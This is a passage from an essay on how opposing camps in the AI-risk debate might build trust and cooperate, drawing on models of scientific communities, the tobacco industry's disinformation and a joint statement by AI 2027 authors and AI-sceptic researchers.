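For the AI dispute, exchanging less at first could mean talking privately before arguing in public. In the year before their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor took part in eight to ten moderated conversations. They found it easier to understand people by talking to them directly, and easier to ask basic questions when the conversation was private and they could edit it before publication. But they declined to give a point-by-point answer to a written critique by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, because they thought each side would just talk past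 the other.

Withholding evidence about AI would be riskier than postponing a public argument about it. Kapoor and colleagues agree that rapid improvements in AI would be dangerous if they happened in secret. They want companies to tell the public quickly about new capabilities, safety incidents and the results of safety tests.

### Trusting people for their record

Lena could instead base her trust in Ian on how often he has been right before. In *Self-Assembling Networks*, Barrett, Skyrms and Mohseni model inquirers who can investigate nature themselves or consult one another. The inquirers differ in how well they investigate, and they repeat whatever has worked for them, so over time they learn whom to consult. They can become much more successful than they would be alone, and even the most talented run a lower risk of error.

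This works because the inquirers in Barrett and colleagues' model find out whether they have succeeded. Nobody can build a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so people would have to judge each other by forecasts on related subjects. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions with known answers, so their records gave little reason to prefer either group.

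A good record on one subject also may not carry over to another. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about the effects on society were, on the whole, not even right about the direction of change. Someone who thinks the danger depends mainly on what AI can do might therefore trust Kokotajlo's forecasts more than someone who thinks it depends on how society responds.

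O'Connor and Weatherall suggest being wary of sources whose data persistently differ from everyone else's, which people can do without knowing the right answer. If B cures 60 percent of patients, honest teams that each treat 100 patients will usually report between 50 and 70 recoveries. A team that kept reporting 45 would soon stand out, whatever its members believed.

The rule fails if most sources share the same fault, and it could lead people to dismiss a team whose better methods produce different results. If several independent teams ran the same AI safety test, researchers could tell whether one team's results were unusual, but not whether the test revealed anything about the risk of catastrophe.

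### Cooperating without agreeing

People who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider more important than agreeing on beliefs. The joint statement contains eleven points of agreement, about half of them on policy. It says that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should test advanced AI systems during and after training.

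The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft after talking to the others, much as a neutral reviewer might.

The joint statement gives no sign that either side persuaded the other about the long term. Between April and November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors did move their median forecasts for the arrival of strong AGI, from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2033 and 2035. But they attributed the changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, not to the discussions.

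Their agreement on policy also has limits. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would force AI companies to be more transparent, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour. But it would slow research too, and they have argued that people needn't worry so much about how fast AI's abilities develop and should concentrate on how AI is used.

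In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also look for shared goals. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and competing powers remain stable enough to make this possible.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose "critical bridging" between AI safety and AI ethics, which means stating clearly where the two disagree while working together on problems they share. They contrast this with attacking the other side, refusing to engage with it, or attending the same events without discussing the disagreements. To find shared problems, they compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Researchers in both fields were concerned about a lack of transparency, results that others can't reproduce, and inadequate governance.

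Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two fields design safety tests together and hold workshops where opponents debate. Their proposal focuses on shared problems instead of reconciling the communities or their values, though they expect joint work could also bring the communities closer. The overlap between the papers shows that the fields have shared problems to work on, but not that joint work would increase trust between them.

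The model of factions suggests that a stable split might end through people who agree with each camp on a different question. Suppose one camp has credences of 0.9 on each of two unrelated questions and the other has 0.1 on each. The camps are 1.13 apart, so with m at 1 they ignore each other's evidence. Someone with a credence of 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on the other is only 0.8 from each camp, so both would give this person's evidence a weight of 0.2.

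Bristow and colleagues recommend being a "surprising validator", someone who says openly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. They mention AI ethics researchers who acknowledge that some recent progress is real, and AI safety researchers who criticize colleagues for dismissing present harms. Such people could pass evidence between the camps as long as each camp still sees them as partly its own.

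### When distrust protects a community

Each of these remedies is risky if some sources are dishonest. In 1954, the heads of major tobacco companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, supposedly to study the effects of smoking on health. As O'Connor and Weatherall describe, the committee selectively shared misleading results to influence people's beliefs, and recipients could hardly tell it from an honest source.

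Suppose a company that sells treatment A always reports that only four of ten patients recovered with B. Each report divides a trusting listener's odds that B is better by 2.25. An honest researcher sees six recoveries in ten on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. One dishonest source cancels out one honest researcher, and two would lead a community with only one honest researcher to the wrong answer. If the reports were anonymous, listeners could not learn to ignore the company.

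Holman and Bruner, in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, studied a similar case, in which a biased agent tests only the worse option and gets artificially good results with it. They found that this agent prevents a community of honest researchers from ever converging on the truth.

The honest researchers did much better when they could learn whom to trust. They compared each new result with what they already believed, and gave its source less weight if the result seemed very unlikely. Unlike O'Connor and Weatherall's rule, this method depends on the evidence a source reports and not on the source's opinion. But it could also divide the community, because some researchers had already come to believe the biased agent's results and so found its later results plausible.

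Agreement-weighted trust gives poor protection against this kind of deception, because distrust helps only if people direct it at unreliable sources. A doctor who already favours A would trust the company more than they would trust an honest researcher who favours B.

Commercial interests also give people in the AI dispute reasons to be careful. Bristow and colleagues point out that talk of extinction can help AI companies attract staff and investors. It can also encourage burdensome rules that protect large companies from competition, and draw attention away from issues such as copyright and surveillance. But a company selling an AI system has a reason to play down its dangers. These interests don't show that either camp is wrong, but they are good reasons to check a company's evidence, whatever one thinks of the risk.

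### The benefits of temporary disagreement

A community can also agree too early. Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that scientists benefit from a period of disagreement, because it gives them time to test every plausible theory. Stubborn people can help by continuing to work on a theory that looks unpromising, as long as they eventually respond to the evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall note that polarization might have a similar benefit, since it preserves different beliefs for longer.

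Zollman's example of four medical researchers shows both the benefit and the danger of trusting each other fully. Because of that trust, two disappointing results were enough to make all four abandon the better treatment.

Now suppose they distrust those who disagree, with m at 3. The most hopeful researcher gives a colleague's bad result a weight of only 0.55, drops from 0.66 to 0.51 in confidence that the new treatment is better, and continues testing. If further results make this researcher certain, distrust will have kept the community from abandoning the treatment. But the other three will then hold beliefs too far from their colleague's to accept the results, unless they become more trusting.

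Disagreement about AI may help in the same way. If everyone had accepted the sceptics' estimates in 2022, fewer people might have looked for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Developers might have built fewer of the systems that now show how well safeguards work if everyone had instead accepted the highest estimates.
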